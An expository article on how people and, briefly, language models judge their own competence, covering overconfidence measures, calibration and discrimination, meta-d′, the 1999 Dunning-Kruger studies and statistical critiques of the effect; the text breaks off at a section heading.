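# Judging one's own competence: the Dunning-Kruger findings, expert overconfidence and language models' self-assessment

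## What it means to judge one's own competence, and how it is measured

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of their own knowledge, ability or performance. Psychologists have compared such judgements with actual results for over a century. The question that has drawn the most attention outside the field is whether people who lack a skill can tell that they lack it. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that they often cannot, because doing something well and recognising that it has gone well draw on the same knowledge.

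The question now also applies to language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. After further training, they can answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks on request. Before giving a model a task, people can ask it whether it can do the task. The answer is useful only if models that would fail tend to answer differently from models that would succeed, and it is not obvious that they do.

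Psychologists use the word metacognition for judging or steering one's own thinking. The word has no agreed meaning in research on language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in *Metacognition in LLMs* that many papers apply it to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. The narrower sense that matters for self-assessment is judging whether one's own answer or performance is good.

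### Three kinds of judgement

A student who has just finished a ten-question quiz can judge her work in three ways. She can say how many answers she got right (a global estimate), how she did compared with the rest of the class (a judgement of placement), or how sure she is of each answer (item confidence). A firm could ask a language model the same kinds of questions about a batch of invoices: what share it would process correctly, whether it would do better than the clerk, and how likely it is to have processed a particular invoice correctly.

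Any of these judgements can be too high, and researchers have often called all of these errors overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds. *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did, as when the student believes she got five answers right but got three. *Overplacement* is thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does, as when she believes she came top but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too certain that one's beliefs are correct. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. In the earlier work that Moore and Healy reviewed, these ranges contained the answer less than half the time.

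Overplacement is measured by subtracting a person's actual lead over others from the lead she believes she has. If a student thinks she beat a classmate by three points but beat him by only one, she has overplaced herself by two. If she did beat him by three, she has made no error.

Moore and Healy then measured all three on the same task. They gave 82 students eighteen trivia quizzes of ten questions each, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payment scheme rewarded honest best guesses. The table gives the averages in quiz points, with minus signs for underestimation and underplacement.

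| Quiz | Actual score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students overrated their own scores but underrated their standing among others. On the easy quizzes, they underrated their scores and overrated their standing. Overestimation and overplacement correlated at −0.64 across the eighteen quizzes. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that the students held with about 90% confidence contained the actual score only 73% of the time. Moore and Healy attribute the reversal between hard and easy quizzes to people knowing their own scores imperfectly and other people's scores even less well. A claim that some group "is overconfident" means little without knowing which judgement the researchers collected and how hard the task was.

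Item confidence mixes overestimation with overprecision when a question has two options. Moore and Healy give the example of an old quiz item that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of "liqueur" has both overestimated their chance of getting the item right and put too much trust in a belief, and no analysis of that single rating can separate the two errors. People also can't be too sure that they picked the wrong option, because they would then switch. About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted used ratings of this kind.

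### Calibration and discrimination

Item confidence gives one number per answer, which researchers can use to measure two different properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. With perfect calibration, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence.

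Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Ben says he is 60% sure of every answer. Ana says she is 80% sure of five answers, of which four are right, and 40% sure of the other five, of which two are right. Both average 60% confidence and are perfectly calibrated, but only Ana's ratings help locate the mistakes. A colleague with time to check five answers would find three of Ana's four errors by checking her 40% group. With Ben's answers, the colleague would have to choose at random and would find two errors on average.

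Confidence ratings can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme case of someone who assigns 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. If such a person, Chloe, also gets six out of ten answers right, her confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, yet she is almost certain of four false answers. Her ratings are very useful to a listener who knows her habits, but they will badly mislead one who takes them at face value. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, complain that researchers often conflate discrimination and calibration when they interpret data.

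The Brier score combines them in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; the score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. Ben scores 0.24, Ana 0.20 and Chloe 0.39. The score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance depends only on how often a person is right. All three people are right six times out of ten, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each of them. Resolution measures how far the success rate in each confidence group lies from the person's overall success rate. Ana is right 80% of the time in one group and 40% in the other. Both rates are 20 points from her overall 60%, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. She has no calibration error, so her score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. Ben has only one group,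 so his resolution is zero.

The outcome variance can make the Brier score misleading for comparing people of different ability. Someone who gets nine out of ten answers right and says 90% every time scores 0.09, far better than Ana, despite having no idea which answer is wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Ana has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 of them, 10 are ties, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 2, so her area is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Ben's pairs are all ties, so his area is 0.5, the value for ratings without information. Chloe's area is 1. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against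 the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves along the scale. Adding ten points to every one of Ana's ratings would worsen her calibration but leave her area unchanged.

### What skill does to confidence

The area under the ROC curve is unaffected by a person's general tendency to sound sure or unsure, but it still depends on how good they are at the task. Signal detection theory, a model of simple decisions, explains why. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes the model in full.

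In a grammar test, a reader has to say whether each sentence is sound or faulty. In the model, every sentence gives the reader an impression of wrongness, which can be weak or strong. Faulty sentences give a stronger impression on average, but random noise spreads the impressions from each kind of sentence into a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader calls a sentence faulty when the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

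Skill at the task is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. This is d′ ("d-prime"). Nobody can observe the curves, but two observable rates are enough to recover the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty sentences that the reader calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound sentences that the reader calls faulty. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A reader with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A more suspicious reader might flag 84% of the faulty sentences and 50% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1 − 0 = 1. Both readers are equally good at telling faulty sentences from sound ones, but the second has a lower cut-off for calling a sentence faulty.

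The reader now also rates their confidence in each answer. Maniscalco and Lau treat this as a second discrimination task, telling one's own right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau explain that a second d′ cannot validly be computed in the same way, from the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that got high confidence, because if the original impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers do not.

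Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, had found a way around this. For any given d′, the model predicts how well confidence ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones if the reader used all the evidence behind the answer. Running the calculation backwards from the reader's actual ratings gives meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce them. Since the two measures are in the same units, they can be compared as a ratio. This ratio, meta-d′/d′, is called metacognitive efficiency, and it is the share of the information available for answering that the reader also used in judging the answer. A ratio of 1 means that no information was lost between the answer and the rating, and 0.7 means that 30% was lost. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when a reader notices a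 slip just after answering.

A person with a low d′ will usually have a low meta-d′ as well, even with faultless self-monitoring. Three hypothetical readers illustrate this. Each places the cut-off midway between the curves, and their confidence depends only on how far the impression lies from the cut-off. The first has a d′ of 2 and gets 84% of the sentences right. This reader's right answers come from impressions that lie on average 1.29 standard deviations from the cut-off, and the wrong answers from impressions only 0.53 away. Distance therefore separates right answers from wrong ones well, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.80. For the second reader, who has a d′ of 1 and gets 69% right, the average distances are 1.01 and 0.64, and the area drops to 0.66. The third has a d′ of 0 and is guessing, so nothing in the evidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the area is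 0.5. The area falls even though all three monitor themselves perfectly, because the weaker readers have less evidence about which of their answers are right.

Efficiency is meant to remove the effect of skill from the comparison. Suppose the reader with a d′ of 2 gave ratings with an area of only 0.66, the same as the weaker reader's. Her meta-d′ would be 1 and her efficiency 0.5, while the weaker reader's efficiency would be 1. The stronger reader would be using only half of her evidence when rating her answers, even though the two readers would seem equally good at judging their own answers by area alone.

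The correction works fairly well on real data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large existing sets of experiments. From the hardest version of a task to the easiest, meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations and the area under the ROC curve by about 2.3. The ratio meta-d′/d′ fell by about 0.2, so it overcorrects slightly.

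This matters for the claim about the unskilled. The model predicts that poor performers' confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones less well than good performers' does, even if nothing is wrong with their self-monitoring, and Fleming and Lau remark that any other result would be strange. A finding that poor performers also have lower *efficiency* would be much more interesting, because it would mean that they make worse use of what they do know.

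A single overall estimate, which is what Kruger and Dunning relied on, cannot show whether people know how well they did. A large gap between estimate and score may come from reluctance to admit a poor result or from being unaware of it. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) points out that an accurate estimate might reflect insight or a lucky guess.

Measuring efficiency takes a lot of data. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers with confidence ratings from each person, but even with 400, the ratio was unstable from one day to the next, with a test-retest reliability of 0.42 on a scale where 1 would mean identical results. This noise can hide a modest relationship between skill and efficiency, so a study that finds none is weak evidence unless it has many participants. Collecting enough answers is easy with language models. Servajean and Servajean collected at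 least 10,000 answers with confidence ratings per task from each of three models.

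## The 1999 experiments and the claim that evaluating a skill takes the skill

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence in it, whether one's own or anyone else's. They gave the example of grammar. Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so a writer who lacks that knowledge will make mistakes and also miss them when rereading. They called this a dual burden, and later researchers call their explanation the dual-burden account.

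People who miss their own mistakes do not necessarily overrate themselves, since they might have no idea how the test went. Kruger and Dunning explain the overrating by assuming that people usually pick the option that seems most reasonable to them. Someone who cannot see what is wrong with an answer will therefore assume that it is right, and someone who does this on most of a test will think that it went well.

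Kruger and Dunning used "incompetent" to mean only less competent than one's peers at a particular task. They made no claim about people who are bad at everything, although the popular version of their finding is that stupid people are too stupid to know it. Writers also confuse matters by using "Dunning-Kruger effect" both for the finding that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most and for the dual-burden account, which is one explanation of that finding. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) complain that Dunning himself switches between the two.

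Earlier researchers had found that novices monitor themselves less well than experts. Novice chess players, for instance, are worse at predicting how often they need to see a position before they can reproduce it, and novice tennis players are worse at telling whether a shot succeeded. According to Kruger and Dunning, nobody had checked whether this leads novices to overrate themselves. They made four predictions:

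1. Less competent people will overestimate their ability and performance much more than competent people do.
2. They will be worse at recognising competence, in themselves and in others.
3. They will therefore learn less about their own standing from seeing other people's work.
4. They can come to see their shortcomings if they become more competent.

Kruger and Dunning point out that the last prediction involves a paradox, because people who can see how bad they were at a skill are no longer bad at it.

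### The same pattern on four tests

All the participants were Cornell University undergraduates. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny they found each of 30 jokes. Kruger and Dunning had sent the same jokes to professional comedians. Eight replied, and Kruger and Dunning excluded one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. Each student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of the remaining seven comedians. The students then rated their "ability to recognize what's funny" on a percentile scale, where 50 meant exactly average among Cornell students and 99 meant the very top.

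Students could reasonably disagree with the seven comedians about what is funny, so the other three studies used questions with right answers. In the second, 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the law school admission test. In the third, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions from a guide to a teachers' examination. In the fourth, 140 students solved ten logic problems about cards. Students in all three studies estimated how their general ability and their test result ranked against other students', and how many questions they had answered correctly. The last estimate matters because people can get their rank wrong by misjudging either themselves or others.

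The table shows the averages for the bottom quarter of scorers on each test.

| Test | Actual percentile | Placed own ability at | Placed own result at | Believed score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 12 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Logical reasoning | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 |
| Card problems | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |

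The lowest scorers overrated their standing by 40 to 57 percentile points. They placed themselves clearly above average on the logic and grammar tests, while their placements on the card problems did not differ reliably from the 50th percentile. These groups were small, with 16, 11, 17 and 37 students, but Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths found the same pattern in 2021 when they repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each. They reported the results in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*.

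Students in the top quarter underrated their standing. On the logical reasoning test, they scored at the 86th percentile but placed their result at the 68th. They thought they had answered 14.0 questions correctly, but they had answered 16.9. The bottom quarter's estimate was nearly the same, at 14.2, so the two groups' errors differed almost entirely because their scores did.

Kruger and Dunning knew that regression to the mean made some of this inevitable. Estimates correlate imperfectly with scores, so people selected for very low scores will on average have less extreme estimates. Kruger and Dunning argued that regression could not explain everything, because the bottom quarter's errors were much larger than the top quarter's. Direct evidence that poor performers cannot recognise good answers would support the dual-burden account better, and the two researchers looked for it in the grammar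 and card studies.

### Grading other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, and all of them came. Each student received the completed tests of five classmates and estimated how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's scores, and the students knew this.

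The bottom quarter graded their classmates' tests less accurately than the top quarter did. The correlation between a student's grades and the true scores averaged 0.37 in the bottom quarter and 0.66 in the top. The bottom quarter's grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions over the five tests, or about three and a half per test, against 9.2 in total for the top quarter. The correlation is the more informative measure because grading everyone too generously by the same amount would not lower it. By this measure, the weaker students had more trouble telling good tests from bad ones. However, a correlation over five tests is noisy, and the difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance.

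The students then looked at their own tests again and repeated their self-ratings. Those in the bottom quarter had now seen several tests better than their own, but their ratings did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. This is what one would expect if they mistook their own wrong answers for right ones. They would then mark a classmate's correct answer to the same question as a mistake, so better work could look worse to them than their own.

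The top quarter, by contrast, raised their percentile placement after seeing their classmates' tests but did not change their estimates of their own scores. They had first placed their grammar result at the 70th percentile, when it was at the 89th, but had judged their own scores well, estimating 16.9 correct answers when they had 16.4. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had misjudged their classmates. Having found the right answers themselves, they assumed that most others had too, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. This would explain why seeing the tests changed only their placement.

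On this view, the lowest scorers overrate their standing because they misjudge themselves, while the highest scorers underrate theirs because they misjudge others. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, tested this in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008). They used data from the three 1999 studies with score estimates and from a later course exam, in which students had also estimated the average student's score. They first worked out how much weight students gave to each estimate when placing themselves. On average, students placed themselves 1 percentile point higher for each additional 1% of the questions they thought they had got right, and 0.56 points lower for each additional 1% they thought the average student had got right. The researchers then replaced one of the two estimates with the true figure and recalculated where the students would have placed their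 test result.

| Group | Actual percentile | Placed own result at | With own score corrected | With average score corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 13 | 58 | 28 | 63 |
| Top quarter | 88 | 74 | 79 | 80 |

If students in the bottom quarter had learned their own scores, their error would have shrunk by two thirds. Learning the average score would have made them more overconfident, because they too had overrated their classmates. This fits the 1999 explanation, provided that students would have revised their placements in line with the weights. The 1999 paper attributed the top quarter's modesty to false consensus, but that accounts for only part of it. Correcting their view of others would have reduced their error by about seven points, and correcting their view of themselves would have reduced it by almost six.

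### Ten minutes of logic training

The grading results showed that students who are bad at grammar are also bad at judging it, but not that the first causes the second. To test whether it does, Kruger and Dunning changed people's competence at the card problems, which the psychologist Peter Wason had introduced in 1966, and checked whether their self-assessment changed too.

In one of them, four cards show A, 7, B and 4. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule holds?

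Only a card with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other would break the rule. The A has to be turned because it might have an even number on the back, and the 4 has to be turned because it might have a vowel. The 7 can't break the rule, because an odd number is allowed with any letter. The B can't break it either, because the rule doesn't restrict consonants.

The answer "A and 7" is tempting because the rule mentions vowels and odd numbers. A solver who chose those cards because they match the rule will probably check the answer the same way and find nothing wrong. Such a solver could get all ten problems wrong and still find them easy.

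After the 140 students had solved the problems and rated themselves, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of them a packet that explained how to test rules of this kind. The others spent the same ten minutes or so on an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again. Their answers and scores stayed the same, so the training could affect only how the students judged them.

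In the bottom quarter, the 19 students who received the training correctly identified an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, almost as many as trained students in the top quarter (9.9). The 18 untrained students correctly identified 3.5. After the training, students lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0 and of its percentile rank from the 51st to the 32nd. They also ranked their general logical ability lower, at the 44th percentile instead of the 55th, even though they had just learned some logic. The untrained students left both percentile estimates unchanged and raised their score estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

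Kruger and Dunning took this as their most conclusive evidence. In a further statistical analysis of the bottom quarter, they found that the training had no further effect on students' overestimation after controlling for the accuracy of the marking. They inferred that the training had worked by improving the students' metacognitive skills.

The marking scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Before the training, the bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten, so students who marked every answer wrong without reading the problems would have had an average marking score of 9.7. The untrained students' 3.5 is just as uninformative. They believed that about 6.3 of their answers were right, and if they marked their tests accordingly, their marking score had to lie between 3.4 and 4.0, however well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The marking score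 and the score estimate are therefore nearly the same measurement, so it is no surprise that one statistically explains the other.

A similar problem affects the untrained students as a whole. Their test scores correlated at 0.75 with their marking accuracy, which Kruger and Dunning read as a link between competence and metacognitive skill. But if all 70 students had confidently marked every answer as right, each student's marking accuracy would have equalled his or her test score, and the correlation would have been perfect even though no one had monitored their own answers. The study shows convincingly that trained students came to know how badly they had done, but it does not show a difference in discrimination, because marking accuracy depends so heavily on how many answers were right.

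### Where the account should and should not apply

Kruger and Dunning thought that people can sometimes recognise their own incompetence. They doubted, for example, that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. Their account applies to domains such as grammar and logic, where competence consists mostly of knowing the rules. In basketball, one can understand the game very well without being able to play it, as many coaches do. An art appraiser can likewise recognise fine calligraphy and know that his own hand is too unsteady to produce it. Golfers can also see where the ball goes. A player does not need to be good at golf to notice that his partner drove the ball 250 yards down the fairway and that his own shot missed the fairway.

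The account also requires that people know enough to think they can answer. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because no answer comes to mind. Kruger and Dunning write that people tend to rate themselves below their peers in such cases, which agrees with Moore and Healy's finding that students underrated their standing on very hard quizzes. People should be most overconfident when they know enough to produce an answer that looks right to them, but not enough to see why it is wrong.

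The Dunning-Kruger pattern sometimes appears outside these limits, which makes the dual-burden account harder to test. In an earlier experiment, McIntosh and colleagues found the pattern when people pointed at a dot or recalled its position after a delay. Knowledge of rules can hardly explain why some people do better than others on such tasks, so the pattern alone is not good evidence for the dual-burden account.

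Kruger and Dunning thought overestimation had causes other than lack of skill, even within the domains they studied. People may want to think well of themselves, define a talent in a way that suits them, remember their successes better than their failures, or forget how good others are. Students outside the bottom quarter also overrated their standing, by an average of just over six percentile points, and Kruger and Dunning concede that their account cannot explain this.

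Kruger and Dunning were also puzzled that the students had not learned from experience how weak their skills were. Undergraduates must have had poor marks for grammar and logical reasoning at some point. Kruger and Dunning suggest that people seldom criticise one another openly, and that failure is harder to interpret than success. Success usually takes skill, effort and some luck, but a person can fail for lack of any one of these, so a weak student can blame a bad mark on not having tried.

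### Real tasks and rewards for accuracy

Students may have little reason to judge themselves carefully on a laboratory test, so Ehrlinger and colleagues looked at tasks that mattered to the participants. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results before leaving a course exam. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 points out of 40 but believed they had scored 30.4, and they placed themselves at the 61st percentile when they were at the 15th.

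At a debating tournament, 58 debaters predicted after each of six preliminary rounds whether they had won. The organisers withheld all results until those rounds were over. Debaters in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The best debaters also overestimated their record, believing they had won 95% when they had won 77%, although they estimated the judges' scores for them almost exactly.

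Another possibility is that poor performers know how badly they did and are too embarrassed to admit it. If so, a reward for accuracy should bring their estimates down. Ehrlinger and colleagues tried this three times:

- At a shooting competition, 46 people, almost all of them gun owners, took a ten-question test on firearm knowledge and safety. Some of them could double their $5 payment if their average confidence came within 5% of their score. The reward did not make the participants' ratings more accurate, and there were signs that it made the lowest scorers more overconfident.
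- Another 57 participants, all students, took a 20-question logic test. After the test, but before the self-ratings, the experimenter promised some of them $100 for stating their score exactly and showed them a pile of hundred-dollar bills. Nobody won the $100, and only two came close enough for a smaller prize.
- In the third experiment, 42 students took a logic test, and some of them expected to explain their answers to a professor afterwards. These students rated themselves slightly higher than the others did.

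The results count against the idea that poor performers are merely saving face, but the groups were too small to rule it out. The bottom quarter consisted of 8 people in the firearms study and 16 in the $100 study, and only some of these had been offered the reward, so a moderate improvement among them could easily have gone unnoticed. The $100 did not help the good students either, which suggests that working out one's own score is hard for everybody. Offering a reward cannot show whether it is harder for people who lack the skill.

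### Missing information or poorer judging

Kruger and Dunning's wording allows for two ways in which a lack of skill could damage self-assessment. They write that people need the same *knowledge* to make a correct judgement as to recognise one, but also that incompetent people lack metacognitive *skills*.

Suppose a student knows the grammar rule for half the questions on a test and guesses the other half. On what may be called the *shared-information reading*, she cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones because she doesn't know the rules she would need to check them. Her judgement is sound, though, so she can still be sure of the answers she knows and unsure of the ones she guessed. On the *shared-skill reading*, judging an answer uses the same ability as producing it, so she is worse at judging and would also confuse the answers she knew with the ones she guessed.

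McIntosh and colleagues consider the first reading likely but not very interesting psychologically, since confidence ratings can hardly contain information the person lacks. The second reading is a stronger claim because it predicts that less skilled people will also have lower metacognitive efficiency.

The shared-information reading has trouble explaining why poor performers think they did *well*. The student in the example could expect to get about half her guesses right on two-option questions, and if she knows that she is guessing, she can estimate her total quite accurately. To overestimate it, she must think she knew some of the answers she got wrong. Dunning (2022) gives an example of this kind of mistake in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*. If someone invests £100 at 5% interest, compounded every year, they will have £265 after 20 years. People who think that money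 grows in a straight line calculate £200 and are quite confident, because they have applied a rule. People without such a theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning reports that the pattern is strongest where people hold systematic misconceptions of this kind.

This suggests that a person's false beliefs may matter as much as their lack of knowledge. If most of the bottom quarter trusted a wrong method and used it throughout, that would also explain why the card problems produced such large errors.

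Dunning also cites a study by Vnuk, Owen and Plummer in which 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test. Only 3 of the 36 realised at the time that they had failed, and only 17 did after watching themselves on video. The video showed what they had done but not what they should have done, so the students who missed their failure may have had good judgement but applied it to wrong or missing knowledge.

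The logic training in 1999 supplied this kind of knowledge. A student who has read how to solve the card problems can work out the right answers, compare them with her own, and see which she got wrong. She needs no better judgement than before. An answer key would have let her mark her test perfectly without learning any logic. Kruger and Dunning come close to acknowledging this when they discuss the trained students in the top quarter, who raised their estimate of how their test score ranked from the 78th percentile to the 87th. They find this unsurprising because these students had learned from the packet that their reasoning was correct. The packet had given them feedback, and it would have given the bottom quarter feedback too, by showing them that their reasoning was wrong.

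The training study therefore supports the shared-information reading. It shows that these students missed their mistakes because they lacked knowledge that ten minutes of reading could provide. It does not support the shared-skill reading, because the students might have judged their answers just as well before the training, given what they then believed. The grading study does not help to decide between the two readings either. To grade a classmate's answer, a student first has to work out the right answer, so someone who knows less grammar will grade less accurately even with faultless judgement.

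A third group, given only an answer key, would have shown whether the answers alone were enough to lower students' self-ratings as much as the training in reasoning did. Testing the shared-skill reading would require comparing the metacognitive efficiency of strong and weak performers. The 1999 data do not allow this comparison because Kruger and Dunning had only ten right-or-wrong marks per student, and almost all the marks in the bottom quarter were for wrong answers.

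## How the same graph can arise without any difference in self-knowledge

If everyone in a group judged their own rank by starting from the same flattering figure and moving it a little up or down depending on how well they really did, their results would look very much like Kruger and Dunning's. Yet the weakest people would be no worse at judging themselves than the strongest. Critics have made versions of this argument since 2002, and many conclude that the Dunning-Kruger pattern is a statistical artifact, meaning that the way researchers analyse the data produces it. But they use "artifact" for several different problems, and not all of them would mean that the overestimation isn't real.

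### One straight line for everybody

The imaginary group follows a simple formula, in which both ranks are percentiles:

self-placement = a + b × actual rank + noise

The slope b is the number of points by which people raise their self-placement for each additional point of actual rank. The noise stands for individual errors that average out to zero at every rank. In a group with perfect self-knowledge, a would be 0, b would be 1 and there would be no noise. Subtracting the actual rank from both sides gives the average error:

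average error = a − (1 − b) × actual rank

If b is below one, the error falls steadily as rank rises, even though a, b and the amount of noise are the same for everyone.

Suppose that people place themselves at the 66th percentile on average and that the slope is 0.2. The average rank is 50, so the intercept a must be 66 − 0.2 × 50 = 56. People at the 12th percentile place themselves at about the 58th, and people at the 87th place themselves at about the 73rd. The weaker group overrates itself by 46 points, and the stronger group underrates itself by 14. In the 1999 humor study, the bottom quarter was also at the 12th percentile and placed itself at the 58th.

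Part of the error comes from the *better-than-average effect*, people's general tendency to place themselves above the average of their peers. In the example, it adds 16 points to everyone's error. The shallow slope adds another 30 points at the 12th percentile and subtracts 30 at the 87th. The two effects add up at the bottom and partly cancel at the top, so strong performers seem to know themselves better.

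The slope does not show how much people know about their rank. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) points out that a slope below one and an imperfect correlation are different things, although writers often confuse them. Without noise, the people in the example would place themselves between 56 and 76, and their answers would rank them in exactly the right order. With a lot of noise, their answers would be nearly useless for ranking them. The famous graph shows only the average of each quarter, and those averages are the same in both cases.

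### Luck, poor insight and using one score twice

A test score depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up, so the lowest scorers include some people who usually do better. If they estimate their scores from their usual performance, they will look overconfident even though they judge their own ability accurately.

The size of this distortion depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences in skill:

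observed slope = true slope × reliability

If people knew their skill exactly, the true slope would be 1, but a test with a reliability of 0.7 would show a slope of 0.7. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the reliability, for instance from how well two halves of the test agree. In the example above, a reliability of 0.7 would mean a true slope of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. People at the 12th percentile of skill would then overrate themselves by about 43 points instead of 46. Luck alone could explain the observed slope of 0.2 only if the test had a reliability of 0.2, and such a test would hardly measure skill.

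The remaining slope of 0.29 reflects a weak link between people's estimates and their skill. Calling this an artifact is misleading, because weak performers do believe they rank about 43 points higher than they do, and anyone who relies on their estimates will be wrong about them. But the graph is not evidence that they are worse at judging themselves than other people are. Strong performers' estimates follow the same line, and their errors are smaller mainly because the common starting point of 66 happens to be closer to their rank.

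Another complaint is that researchers use the same score to sort people into groups and to check their estimates. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double-dipping and argue that it makes regression to the mean as severe as it can be. A student who loses three points through bad luck may fall into the bottom group as a result, and those same points also widen the gap between her estimate and her score. Sorting students by the odd-numbered questions and checking their estimates against the even-numbered ones would avoid this, because bad luck on one half does not usually carry over to the other. Splitting the test this way removes only the part of the pattern that luck creates.

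*Estimating the relationship between skill and overconfidence* (2017) applies a correction of this kind to economics students who predicted their exam grades. The method, instrumental variables, uses a second measure of performance, here the students' grade point average. In effect, it predicts each exam grade from the grade point average and relates overconfidence to the predicted grade, so that luck on the day of the exam doesn't affect who counts as unskilled. The less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker than in an ordinary regression, which suggests that luck accounted for only part of the pattern.

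The correction assumes that luck in the exam is unrelated to luck in the earlier grades, and that errors in those grades do not carry over into students' predictions. A student whose average overstates her skill may predict a high grade because of that average. Her prediction would then seem to follow her skill more closely than it does, and the correction would remove too much of the pattern.

### Random data

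Several critics have made their point with simulated data. Magnus and Peresetsky describe a simulation in which Ackerman and colleagues used two random variables, with a correlation of only 0.19, to represent real and self-reported knowledge. It produced graphs like the one from 1999. Nuhfer and colleagues later ran a similar simulation in Excel. According to McGill University's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021), the psychologist Patrick McKnight had been teaching the effect to his students until he repeated Nuhfer's simulation in other software and became convinced that the effect was an artifact of the measurement.

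In the extreme case, people place themselves at random, picking any percentile from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Every quarter then places itself at 50 on average. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, overrates itself by 37.5 points, and the top quarter underrates itself by the same amount. In the published graph, the bottom quarter's errors are larger than the top quarter's, so the simulation would have to include the better-than-average effect to reproduce it.

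*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues on algebraic grounds that the graph shows little more than a variable's correlation with itself. The pattern relates people's rank to their error, but the error is self-placement minus rank, so rank appears on both sides. If rank and self-placement are unrelated and vary equally widely, rank and error will have a correlation of −0.71.

The algebra is correct, but the overestimation could still be real. If people rated themselves at random, they would know nothing about how they had done, and the low scorers really would overrate themselves. Testing whether people know their rank requires comparing them with a group that does know it. In that group, the error would be zero at every rank, even though rank would still appear on both sides of the comparison.

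The simulations weaken the dual-burden account, however. Everyone's estimate is equally uninformed in them, so the simulated low scorers have no special difficulty judging themselves. Since the graph still looks much the same, it cannot show that self-knowledge is worse among low scorers. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to asking whether such effects are "real" in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021). He thinks they vary in size and direction, and that the useful question is what is really going on.

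### Easy tasks and hard tasks

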